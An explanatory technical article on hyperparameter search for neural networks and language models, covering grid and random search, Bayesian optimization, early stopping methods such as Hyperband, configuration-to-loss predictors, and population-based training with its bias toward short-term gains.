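# Hyperparameter sweeps, population-based training and hyperparameter transfer in large models

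## Hyperparameters, training stages and what it means to delegate a choice

A hyperparameter is a setting of a training run that is chosen outside the training itself, such as the learning rate, the amount of data in each step or the number of layers. The weights, by contrast, are the numbers inside the model that change at every step as it learns. A large language model has billions of weights and far fewer hyperparameters, but one bad hyperparameter value can waste a run that occupies hundreds of processors for a month.

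People have mostly set hyperparameters by habit and trial and error. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* describes an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" and says experts readily admit that some of what they do may not be well justified. The alternative is to let a program try settings, compare the results by some number and keep whatever scores best. Its forms include plain sweeps over a list of values, population-based training (which changes settings during the runs), maximal update parametrization (which carries settings from narrow models to wide ones) and, more recently, language-model agents that edit the training code. All of them raise the questions of which training decisions people no longer make and whether the score that replaced their judgment tracks how the finished model behaves.

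### A training step and its loss

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over N tokens the loss is the average:

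L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens; w)

One training step draws a batch of text, computes this loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The step then moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to its gradient. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on 11 trillion tokens in batches of 2.36 million, or more than four and a half million steps.

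Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training. It often appears as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on how the text is split into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives bits per byte for comparing models that split text differently. This measure averages the loss over the raw bytes of the text.

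### The stages

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of general text. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as still making the right tokens likely, but with only the response tokens counted in the loss.

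In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from a correct next token to copy. It generates whole answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which answer is better. For mathematics and code, it may come from a checker that returns +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training.

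Developers watch perplexity during pretraining. Afterwards, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, they turn to accuracy on questions with known answers, or to the share of problems the model solves within some number of attempts. For open-ended answers they may use a judge win rate, which is how often another model prefers the new model's answer to a reference answer. So a search over pretraining settings usually compares losses on human text, while a search over reinforcement-learning settings may compare scores produced by a model.

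### Five settings and how they go wrong

Most language-model training uses an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) called AdamW. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, m̂, and another of their squares, v̂. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write its two updates as follows, here with η for the learning rate, λ for weight decay and ε for a tiny constant that keeps the division stable:

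w′ = wₜ − ηₜ · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

wₜ₊₁ = w′ − ηₜ · λ · wₜ

The learning rate η scales the whole parameter update. If it is too low, training uses up its budget with little progress. A rate that is too high makes the steps overshoot, and the loss can rise sharply and never recover.

The second line is weight decay λ, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. With η at 0.0002 and λ at 0.1, each step shrinks each weight by one part in 50,000. Too little weight decay can make long runs less stable, and too much undoes recent gradient updates.

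Batch size is the amount of data in one step, counted here in tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients and need many steps. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the model needs more total text to reach the same loss. Averaging over B samples makes the variance of a plain gradient step proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate, so keeping steps equally noisy when the batch grows by a factor of k means multiplying the learning rate by √k. For AdamW, this is a rule of thumb. Google warns that changing the batch size usually means retuning most of the other settings from the start.

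A schedule specifies how a setting changes during a training run. The learning rate normally warms up from zero, stays high for a while, then decays. Keeping it too high at the end prevents the weights from settling, while lowering it too early wastes the remaining data on tiny steps. Developers almost always pick a shape for the schedule and tune the few numbers that define it, rather than search for a separate learning rate for each of the millions of steps. For example, a triangular schedule over T steps needs only a peak η_max and a warmup length S. The rate at step t is η_max · t/S up to step S and η_max · (1 − (t − S)/(T − S)) after it.

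Initialization scale is the size of the random weights at the start of training. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a standard deviation σ = d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the usual γ of 1/2 gives about 0.022, and γ = 1 gives about 0.0005. The network's internal features hardly develop during training if the weights start too large, and if they start too small, each layer adds almost nothing and the input passes through nearly unchanged. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes what a wrong scale can do to the attention layers, which let tokens draw on one another. All tokens can end up with similar representations, or attention can concentrate on a few tokens and training becomes unstable.

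### Two nested problems

Write w for the weights and h for the hyperparameters. Choosing h is then one optimization problem wrapped around another:

inner: w(h) = the weights that training returns when it minimizes the training loss under settings h

outer: choose h from H to minimize F(h) = M(w(h), V)

H is the search space, the settings and ranges that the search may try. V is the validation data, and M is the metric. F is the outer objective, the number the search uses to compare runs. The term comes from work such as *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018). When a higher score is better, as with a win rate, the outer problem maximizes F instead of minimizing it.

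Minimizing the training loss over w and h together fails for hyperparameters meant to restrain the fit. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty on large weights. The penalty can only add to the training loss, so joint minimization always chooses the smallest available penalty strength, whatever the data. Such hyperparameters therefore have to be chosen on separate validation data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists overfitting through repeated use of the validation set among the limits of this method. After enough comparisons on the same validation set V, the winner is partly the run that happened to suit V. An unbiased final estimate needs a third set of data that the search never used.

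Gradient descent solves the inner problem but usually fails on the outer one. Some hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices and have no gradient. For the others, computing the gradient of F means working backward through every operation of the training run, and the direct method stores all the intermediate results. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes terabytes of memory even for MNIST, a toy dataset of handwritten digits. They instead save a few checkpoints and replay the training steps between them. With a branching factor of 10 and 10,000 training steps, this means keeping on the order of 40 saved states and doing about five times the computation of a single run.

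Even when the gradient can be computed, it may be useless. Under standard training routines, a tiny change in a setting can completely change the outcome of the run. Engstrom and colleagues report that the gradients are often infinite, so they also redesign the training routine to make the outcome vary smoothly. Most searches don't use gradients and treat F as a black box, which means choosing h, training the model and recording the score. For the largest language models even this is infeasible, because each evaluation of F requires a full training run. People instead search on a proxy model, a small model that stands in for the one they want to train and takes less compute to train.

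### What counts as delegating a choice

From here on, a delegated choice means a setting whose value a rule determines from metric scores, without a person picking it. This definition distinguishes four cases that are easy to confuse.

In the first case, the value is an inherited default. SmolLM3 used a weight decay of 0.1, which Han and colleagues call a kind of default across the pretraining runs whose settings are public. Initialization scale is often set in library code that many users never see. Such a value is not delegated, because it was chosen for the new model neither by a person's deliberation nor by a score. Somebody may have tuned it earlier for different data and a different architecture. Hugging Face also raises the possibility that a published learning rate "was picked early in development and never revisited."

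In the second, a person reads a sweep and chooses. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in chosen hyperparameters. For SmolLM3, the team compared several learning rates on shorter runs. A rate of 0.0002 clearly beat 0.0001, and 0.0003 was slightly better still. The team chose 0.0002 because they judged the small gain from 0.0003 not worth the added risk of instability over a long run. A rule that picked the best score would have chosen 0.0003. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends a similar division of labor, in which people read training curves and weigh candidate changes, then use automatic search for the final tuning.

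The third case is a value that a formula or a search computes and people then accept. For example, a team fits a curve to the best learning rates from many small runs, enters the size of the planned run, and trains with the resulting learning rate. Although someone could have refused that value, the choice is delegated as long as nobody substitutes another.

In the fourth, a program changes the value during the run in response to scores, and the new value takes effect before anyone has seen it. An ordinary learning rate schedule does not belong here because it changes the rate at every step in a way set in advance, regardless of any measurement.

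Even this last kind of delegation leaves people a lot to decide. Suppose a program pauses a run every 2,000 steps and makes three copies, one with the current learning rate of 0.0002, one with half that rate and one with double. It trains each copy for 200 more steps, measures validation loss, keeps the copy with the lowest loss and deletes the others. If the loss is 2.412 at the current rate, 2.405 at half and 2.431 at double, the program continues the run at 0.0001, a rate that no person chose.

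But people still defined the search space by letting the learning rate change only by factors of two and keeping weight decay fixed. They chose validation loss on one particular body of text as the outer objective. They set the budget at two discarded copies of 200 steps in every 2,000, which adds a fifth to the computing. They also wrote the acceptance rule, under which any improvement wins, however small. If the rule had required a gap of 0.01, the learning rate would have stayed at 0.0002. Hugging Face describes a real procedure of this type for batch size, in which a trial branch with larger batches takes over only if its loss curve matches the original's. The researchers set the tolerance for a match and the length of the trial by hand.

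### Scale error and metric error

The 200-step contest in the example is biased toward cutting the learning rate, even where the higher rate would have reached a lower loss by the end of the run. This is because a cut tends to lower the loss soon afterwards, which is also one reason schedules end with a decay. More generally, as Franceschi and colleagues point out, a method that adjusts settings mid-run cannot use the true objective, because measuring it would require finishing the run.

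This is a form of scale error, in which settings rank differently in a small or short run than in the full one. A learning rate that works best on a model with 100 million weights may be too high for one with 100 billion. Scale error is visible in the metric itself if there is enough compute to train the large model under both settings, since the one that did worse in the small run then does better. Hugging Face advises repeating small tests at the target size wherever the computing budget allows.

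Metric error can occur even when the full run goes exactly as the small one predicted. A model can reach the lowest validation loss of all the candidates and still be worse at what its makers wanted, for example by being harder to fine-tune or less safe in use, because the metric is only a stand-in for that behavior. A larger proxy model or a longer search does not fix this, and only a separate measurement of the behavior can reveal it. Google's tuning advice assumes the reader has already found metrics "as representative as possible" of what matters in deployment. Han and colleagues note that the usual working assumption in pretraining is that a lower validation loss also yields a more capable model after post-training. Tuning reinforcement learning by reward score rests on a similar assumption, that a higher score means a better answer.

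## Sweeps and Bayesian optimization

### Grids and random draws

The simplest sweep is a grid search, which trains one model for every combination of a few chosen hyperparameter values and selects the combination with the lowest validation loss. Trying three learning rates and three weight decays takes nine runs. Each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs by the number of values tried for it, so five values for each of six hyperparameters take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs.

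Random search covers the same ranges but draws each trial's values at random. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued for it with a picture of nine trials over two settings, only one of which has much effect. The grid tests only three values of that setting, each in three trials that differ only in the other setting. Nine random trials test nine values of it, and nobody needs to know beforehand which setting matters more.

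Random search's advantage over grid search depends on how often a few settings dominate. Bergstra and Bengio trained small image-classifying networks with seven hyperparameters and estimated how sensitive accuracy was to each. Between one and four of them mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered varied by dataset. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. On deep belief networks, however, an older design with 32 settings to choose, random search equaled an expert-guided search on four of seven datasets, beat it on one and did worse on two.

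If good settings make up a fraction q of the search space, then K random trials hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. At q = 0.05, 59 trials give a 95% chance. The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, but q shrinks as more of them matter. Franceschi and colleagues give an example with three hyperparameters that must each fall in the correct half of their range, so q is 1/8. A 95% chance then takes 23 trials. With six such hyperparameters, it would take 191.

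People still choose the distribution to draw from, and a poor choice can waste most of the trials. If learning rates were drawn evenly between 0.00001 and 0.1, nine in ten would be above 0.01, and only about one in 500 would be below the 0.0002 that SmolLM3 used. The usual remedy is to draw evenly on a logarithmic scale. Random points also clump, so four random points in a square land in four different quarters less than 10% of the time. Sobol' sequences, which spread points more evenly, did a few percentage points better than random draws in Bergstra and Bengio's simulations.

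### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, unlike grid and random search. It first fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the loss at any hyperparameter setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function then uses the predicted loss and its uncertainty to score how useful a trial at each setting would be. The program trains a real model at the highest-scoring setting, adds the measured loss to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

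The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the losses at any group of settings as jointly normal. A kernel κ(h, h′) specifies how strongly the losses at two settings go together, and it is large when the settings are close. After some trials with losses y, the prediction at a new setting h has mean m and variance s²:

m(h) = μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

s²(h) = κ(h, h) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

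Here μ is the loss expected before any trial, k holds the covariances between h and the settings already tried, K holds the covariances among those settings, and σ² is the variance of the noise from sources such as random initial weights.

Suppose the surrogate starts with a mean loss of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10 everywhere, and a single noiseless trial gives 2.50. At a nearby setting whose loss has a correlation of 0.9 with that trial, the mean moves to 2.60 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 2.51 and the standard deviation falls to 0.10 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.044. At a distant setting with a correlation of 0.1, the mean moves to 2.59 and the standard deviation hardly changes.

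The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement. Let f* be the lowest loss so far and Y the unknown loss at a candidate setting, with predicted mean m and standard deviation s. The improvement is f* − Y if the candidate turns out better and zero if it doesn't. Its average is

EI = (f* − m) P(z) + s p(z), with z = (f* − m)/s

where P and p are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal. The first term rewards a low predicted loss, and the second rewards uncertainty.

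Take f* = 2.50 and two candidates. Candidate A has m = 2.48 and s = 0.01, so it is almost certainly a little better than the best run so far. Candidate B has m = 2.52 and s = 0.08, so it is probably worse but might be much better.

A: z = 2, EI = 0.02 × 0.977 + 0.01 × 0.054 ≈ 0.020

B: z = −0.25, EI = −0.02 × 0.401 + 0.08 × 0.387 ≈ 0.023

The program tries B. A rule that maximized the probability of any improvement would have picked A, which has a 98% chance of improvement compared with 40% for B. That rule would tend to take small, safe steps. Another common rule, the lower confidence bound, picks the candidate with the lowest m − κs, where κ is a number the user sets. With κ = 2, it also picks B, which scores 2.36 compared with 2.46 for A.

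The computation needed to refit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, which becomes impractical at a few thousand, and good kernels are hard to design for search spaces with many dimensions or many yes-or-no choices. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) handles such spaces better. It splits the finished trials into roughly the best 15% and the rest, then estimates each group's density over the search space, l(h) for the best trials and g(h) for the rest. It draws candidates from l and tries the one with the highest ratio l(h)/g(h), which approximately maximizes expected improvement over the loss that separates the groups. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, the paper that introduced TPE, says people traditionally tuned hyperparameters themselves because they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible.

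CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches without a surrogate. It draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, moves the center to a weighted average of the best half and re-estimates the spread from those settings. If the low losses lie along a diagonal, for example because a higher learning rate needs a lower weight decay, the distribution stretches along it, and more of the next batch is drawn in that direction.

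### Tuning AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an early case with published figures. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes tuning 3 to 10 hyperparameters at a time. These controlled the search AlphaGo ran during a game, such as how widely it explored moves and how long it spent on each. The team already had reasonably robust methods for tuning the neural networks, so they did not use Bayesian optimization for network training.

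They had first tried a grid, varying one setting at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. Testing every combination at that rate would have taken about 12 years. With a Gaussian process and expected improvement, they needed only 50 games per trial. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error over 50 games is about 7 percentage points, so a single score of 57% could easily be luck. They gave the Gaussian process an estimate of this noise for each trial, and at the end chose the combination with the highest predicted win rate instead of the highest observed one.

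In two rounds of development before the match, tuning raised the win rate against the untuned version of the same program from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. Tuning the formula for thinking time gave a 66.5% win rate against a fixed 30 seconds per move. The resulting values were very different from the hand-tuned defaults. Some settings interacted so strongly that changing them one at a time, or even in pairs, could not have found the same values.

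The search also influenced design decisions that people made themselves. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by playing games out quickly to the end. As the program developed, tuning gave more and more weight to the network, and the team eventually dropped the quick playouts. The outer objective was unusually close to the real goal of winning games, although every opponent in these tests was another copy of AlphaGo. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Bayesian optimization also set the hyperparameters of the successor AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero then reused those values.

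### Stopping bad runs early

A search can also save compute by giving up on weak settings before their runs finish. Successive halving trains many settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer and repeats. Suppose a full run takes 81 units of compute, where a unit might be one pass over the data, and the program keeps the best third at each stage, or rung:

| Rung | Settings | Units for each | Units for the rung |
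|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 81 × 81 = 6,561 for training every setting in full. If the program saves each model and resumes it at the next rung instead of starting over, the total falls to 297.

The weak point is the first cut, which drops two-thirds of the settings after 1/81 of a run. Starting with fewer settings and training each for longer is safer but explores less, and the better trade-off depends on how soon good settings stand out. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) tries several trade-offs. With the numbers above, it runs successive halving five times, starting with 81 settings at 1 unit, 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 6 at 27 and 5 at the full 81, which is plain random search. On a small digit-recognition network, the version that started with 27 settings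 did best, and the full Hyperband procedure did nearly as well without anyone having to guess the best version in advance. On three image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, though on one of them a Bayesian method with its own early stopping beat it.

Successive halving also leaves machines idle, because every run on a rung has to finish before any can move up. One slow run holds up the rest, and on the top rung a single machine works while the others wait. The asynchronous version, ASHA, promotes a setting as soon as it ranks in the top third of the results so far on its rung. If no setting qualifies, a free machine starts a new random one on the lowest rung. Some settings move up only because the early results they were compared with were weak. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, estimate about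 √n such mistakes among n settings on the lowest rung, or roughly 100 in 10,000. They ran ASHA on 500 machines at once. Ordinary Bayesian optimization makes poor use of that many, because each proposal depends on the results of earlier trials.

All of these methods need the early ranking to resemble the final one. According to the Hyperband paper, an early comparison of two settings is safe once each loss differs from its final value by no more than half the gap between the two final losses. If two settings will end at 2.40 and 2.42, each loss must be within 0.01 of its final value. Comparisons among the best settings therefore take the longest to become reliable.

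Early results are least reliable when learning curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a database of learning curves, tests successive halving on a group of learning algorithms whose curves often cross. When the first rung used only 16 training examples, the procedure missed both the best and the second-best candidate in about 80% of cases. It did considerably better when the first rung used 59. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a language model on a badly chosen mix of data can even make it worse at its task the longer it trains.

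There is also evidence that crude early stopping works well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) defends dropping weak settings after a single pass over the data, based on tests on regression and classification tasks. That rule does not carry over directly to language-model pretraining, where one pass may be most of the run. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) is closer to current practice and covers direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Picking the leading setting at step 400, about a fifth of the way through, found the eventual best setting for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but not for the 1-billion-parameter model. In that model, the eventual best setting first took the lead at step 1,400, and the ranking shifted again near the end.

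### Why the full-size run gets no search

The successive-halving example uses 405 units, as much as five full runs. That is little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a frontier language model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Doing those runs five times would have taken half the year's budget, and doing them 50 times would have taken five times the budget. Time is just as much of an obstacle for Bayesian optimization, since 20 one-month trials run one after another take nearly two years.

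Even for fine-tuning, searching hyperparameters directly can take too much compute. Chen, Leong and colleagues give the example of a budget of 50,000 training steps, which allows only 50 trials at 1,000 steps each. Their method, JoBS, uses part of the budget for full runs at varied settings, then trains a small neural network on them to predict the score at step 1,000 from the first 100 steps. After 20 full runs, the remaining 30,000 steps allow 300 short trials instead of 30 long ones. Bayesian optimization then treats the prediction errors as noise. More full runs make the predictor more accurate but leave fewer steps for trials. In their tests, JoBS beat ordinary Bayesian optimization on a range of tasks.

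In pretraining, where developers search on proxy models, Bayesian optimization can choose which small runs to do. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones. The program starts with runs that need little compute and gradually moves to larger ones, while the surrogate estimates the losses of runs that nobody has done. In a test that replayed existing sweeps, the program used 1% of the compute of a full grid, and the resulting law's predictions differed from the full grid's by 1.6% on average at 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Both sets of predictions are extrapolations six or seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and there is no measured loss at that size to check them against. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy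 Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to formulas for the best hyperparameters, choosing each run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the formula's coefficients relative to the compute it uses.

### Predicting the loss of a whole configuration

Standard scaling laws assume that someone has already tuned everything else. The Chinchilla law, for example, predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D alone:

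L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants fitted to past runs. Two runs of the same size get the same prediction even if one has a terrible learning rate. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) instead trained a model to predict the loss from all of a run's settings, including the optimizer, learning rate, schedule, weight decay, batch size and numbers of layers and attention heads.

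The predictor is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model chosen because it can read a list that mixes words and numbers. Names such as "adamw" enter as ordinary text, while a small added network converts each number into the model's internal format. The model predicts the difference between a run's loss and the loss given by a Chinchilla law fitted to the best training runs, so it mainly has to learn the effect of the settings. Fine-tuning first adjusts only the added network and the output layer, then all the weights.

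The data came from the public logs of two projects. Marin's runs vary the optimizer and many other settings, while StepLaw's vary only the learning rate and batch size at each model and data size. Zhang and colleagues trained on 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million parameters and held back 1,109 runs of larger ones, up to about 1.2 billion. They also held back 796 runs in the familiar size range. The average absolute errors in the final loss were:

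| Predictor | Marin, familiar sizes | Marin, larger | StepLaw, familiar sizes | StepLaw, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
| Chinchilla law | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |

The language model clearly helps on Marin, where many settings change together. On StepLaw, the decision trees do about as well as the language model. A 135-million-parameter network trained from scratch does better than both on the larger models, at 0.0199.

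An average error of 0.02 in predicted loss can exceed the difference in loss between two good learning rates. The predictions may still rank the two correctly, because an error that affects every setting at one model size equally leaves their order unchanged. To pick settings, a program predicts the loss of each candidate configuration without training it, then takes the one with the lowest prediction. Zhang and colleagues tried this for learning rate and batch size on StepLaw's held-out sizes, where exhaustive sweeps had already located the true optimum. The chosen settings came close to it and did about as well as those from a formula designed for just these two hyperparameters.

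On the larger models, however, the predictor tended to choose learning rates that were too high, especially far from its training data, as with 1.07 billion parameters and 57 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it carries over a bias from small models, which tolerate higher rates. This error may be harder to catch because, before training the predictor, they removed runs that were unstable or had failed to converge, which left few examples of what happens when a learning rate is much too high.

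## Population-based training: changing settings during a run

Population-based training (PBT) changes hyperparameters during a training run, whereas grid search, random search and Bayesian optimization usually keep them fixed. PBT trains several models at once, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. At regular intervals, it copies weights from stronger models into the weakest ones, which then continue training with slightly altered settings.

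A parallel sweep also trains many models at once, but its runs never exchange anything, and it produces a fixed setting. PBT produces a trained model and the schedule of settings under which its weights were trained.

### The algorithm

The method comes from DeepMind. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, start with a population of models whose weights and hyperparameters are random. Each member then repeats four steps:

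1. Train the weights by gradient descent under the member's current hyperparameters, for example for 2,000 steps.
2. Evaluate the model. The resulting score is the member's fitness.
3. Copy. A member in the bottom 20% of the population picks a random member from the top 20% and takes over its weights and hyperparameters. All other members skip to the next round of training.
4. Alter the copied hyperparameters, either by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 at random or by drawing a new value from the original range.

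Fitness can be any number, because population-based training doesn't need its gradient. A translation model can train on the usual loss while the procedure selects members by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Members can also train without waiting for one another. The procedure takes about as long as a single run, but N members use N times the computation.

Here is an invented example with four members that differ in learning rate. Each round lasts 1,000 steps, higher scores are better, and only the worst member copies:

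| Member | Rate, round 1 | Score | Rate, round 2 | Score | Rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 31 | 0.0001 | 38 | 0.000256 |
| B | 0.0002 | 36 | 0.0002 | 45 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.0004 | 40 | 0.0004 | 47 | 0.0004 |
| D | 0.0008 | 22 | 0.00032 | 49 | 0.00032 |

After the first round, C is first and D is last. D copies C's weights and learning rate, and its new rate is multiplied by a randomly drawn factor of 0.8, so it continues at 0.00032. After the second round, D is first and A is last, so A copies D's weights and learning rate. The factor is again 0.8, and A continues at 0.000256.

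If A finishes round 3 with the best score, the winning weights have trained at 0.0004, then 0.00032, then 0.000256. Nobody set that schedule in advance, and no single member followed it from the start. The population has also become less varied, because A, C and D all descend from the weights C had after its first 1,000 steps.

### The 2017 results

Jaderberg and colleagues mostly compared PBT with random search using the same number of models. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, PBT raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games the average rose from 147% to 181%, and on six small StarCraft II tasks from 36% to 39%. In English-to-German translation, the baseline was a schedule heavily tuned by hand and with Bayesian optimization. PBT raised the test score slightly, from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU, and found a learning rate schedule much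 like the hand-tuned one.

For an image generator, the researchers reported the Inception score, which uses a classifier to rate generated images. During the search, they compared the models in the population using a version of the score based on a different classifier, so that the search would not directly optimize the reported score. The reported score rose from 6.45 to 6.89.

On DeepMind Lab, training with PBT's final settings fixed from the start did worse than PBT itself. Copying only weights or only hyperparameters gave part of the benefit. Populations of 10 or fewer were unreliable, and 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

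### Greediness

PBT ranks members by their current performance, so it favors settings that improve performance before the next comparison. Like the 200-step contest described earlier, it is biased toward cutting the learning rate, so members with high rates lose the early comparisons and are replaced.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) found that PBT produced a worse learning-rate schedule than a hand-designed one on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. The PBT run had 50 members that competed on validation accuracy every 2,400 steps, and it began lowering the learning rate right away. A new network trained with the resulting schedule reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-designed schedule, which keeps the rate high until the 30th pass over the data.

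The same thing happens in reinforcement learning if training goes on long enough. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 agents at a time on simulated robots in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on three of five tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four, and on a walking task it scored 3,870 against random search's 7,005. In one run on a humanoid robot, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. That task has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent with a low learning rate has trouble escaping them.

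Besides the problem of low learning rates, repeated copying makes the population more alike. Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every hyperparameter at its default, so that PBT only copied weights. This version still fell behind independent runs on some tasks. On two others, copying alone beat independent runs, and adding hyperparameter tuning made the results worse. Some of PBT's benefit therefore comes from spreading the weights of lucky runs rather than from finding good settings.

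### Attempts to fix it

Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. One group competes on current accuracy, as in ordinary PBT. The other groups compete on how fast their networks improve. To measure this, an extra worker, called an evaluator, trains a copy of a network's weights with settings from the next greedier group. A network with a high learning rate and poor current accuracy can therefore win if it improves quickly once the rate drops. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, the schedules FIRE PBT found reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as the hand-designed schedule. The experiment used 50 workers and 50 times as much compute as a single run.

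*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduces population-based bandits (PB2), which chooses new settings with a Gaussian process instead of the random factors of 0.8 and 1.2. The Gaussian process predicts the gain in score over the next interval from the hyperparameters and the time, and gives older results less weight. PB2 picks the settings for which the predicted gain plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest, which is an upper confidence bound rule. When several members need new settings at once, it lowers the uncertainty around settings that other members are about to try, so that the members spread out.

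PB2 helps small populations most. With four members, ordinary PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks, and PB2 beat both on those three. When the researchers allowed unreasonably large batch sizes on one task, with populations of eight or fewer, PB2 still reached a median score of 203, compared with −12 for PBT.

PB2 also has a mathematical guarantee. If the relation between settings and gains changes slowly enough, the average shortfall from the best choice in each interval shrinks toward zero. This guarantee doesn't address greediness, because it defines the best choice as the one with the largest gain in that interval. A high learning rate that gains little now but makes later gains possible counts as a mistake. Doulazmi and colleagues found that PB2 also fell behind random search in long runs, although their population of 32 was larger than PB2 was designed for.

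In *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022) start a new generation of networks whenever progress stalls. The new networks, possibly with different numbers and sizes of layers, are first trained to imitate the best of the old ones. They inherit its behavior but not its exact weights, which helps them escape an early dead end. Within a generation, a Bayesian search restricted to settings near the best so far chooses the hyperparameters. On a simulated running task the method scored 13,450, against 8,455 for PBT and 10,340 for the better of two random searches. The schedules it found lowered the learning rate and raised the batch size over time, as people usually do. On the humanoid task, however, it did better without changing the architecture. Wan and colleagues concede that the fixed interval between comparisons can still make the method favor short-term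 gains.

The interval between comparisons is a hyperparameter of PBT that people have to choose. Doulazmi and colleagues run four groups, which compare their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If a member of a faster group overtakes one in a slower group, the slower group may copy its weights but not its hyperparameters, because those may have fallen too low. On the walking task, this method raised the score after a billion steps to 9,545.

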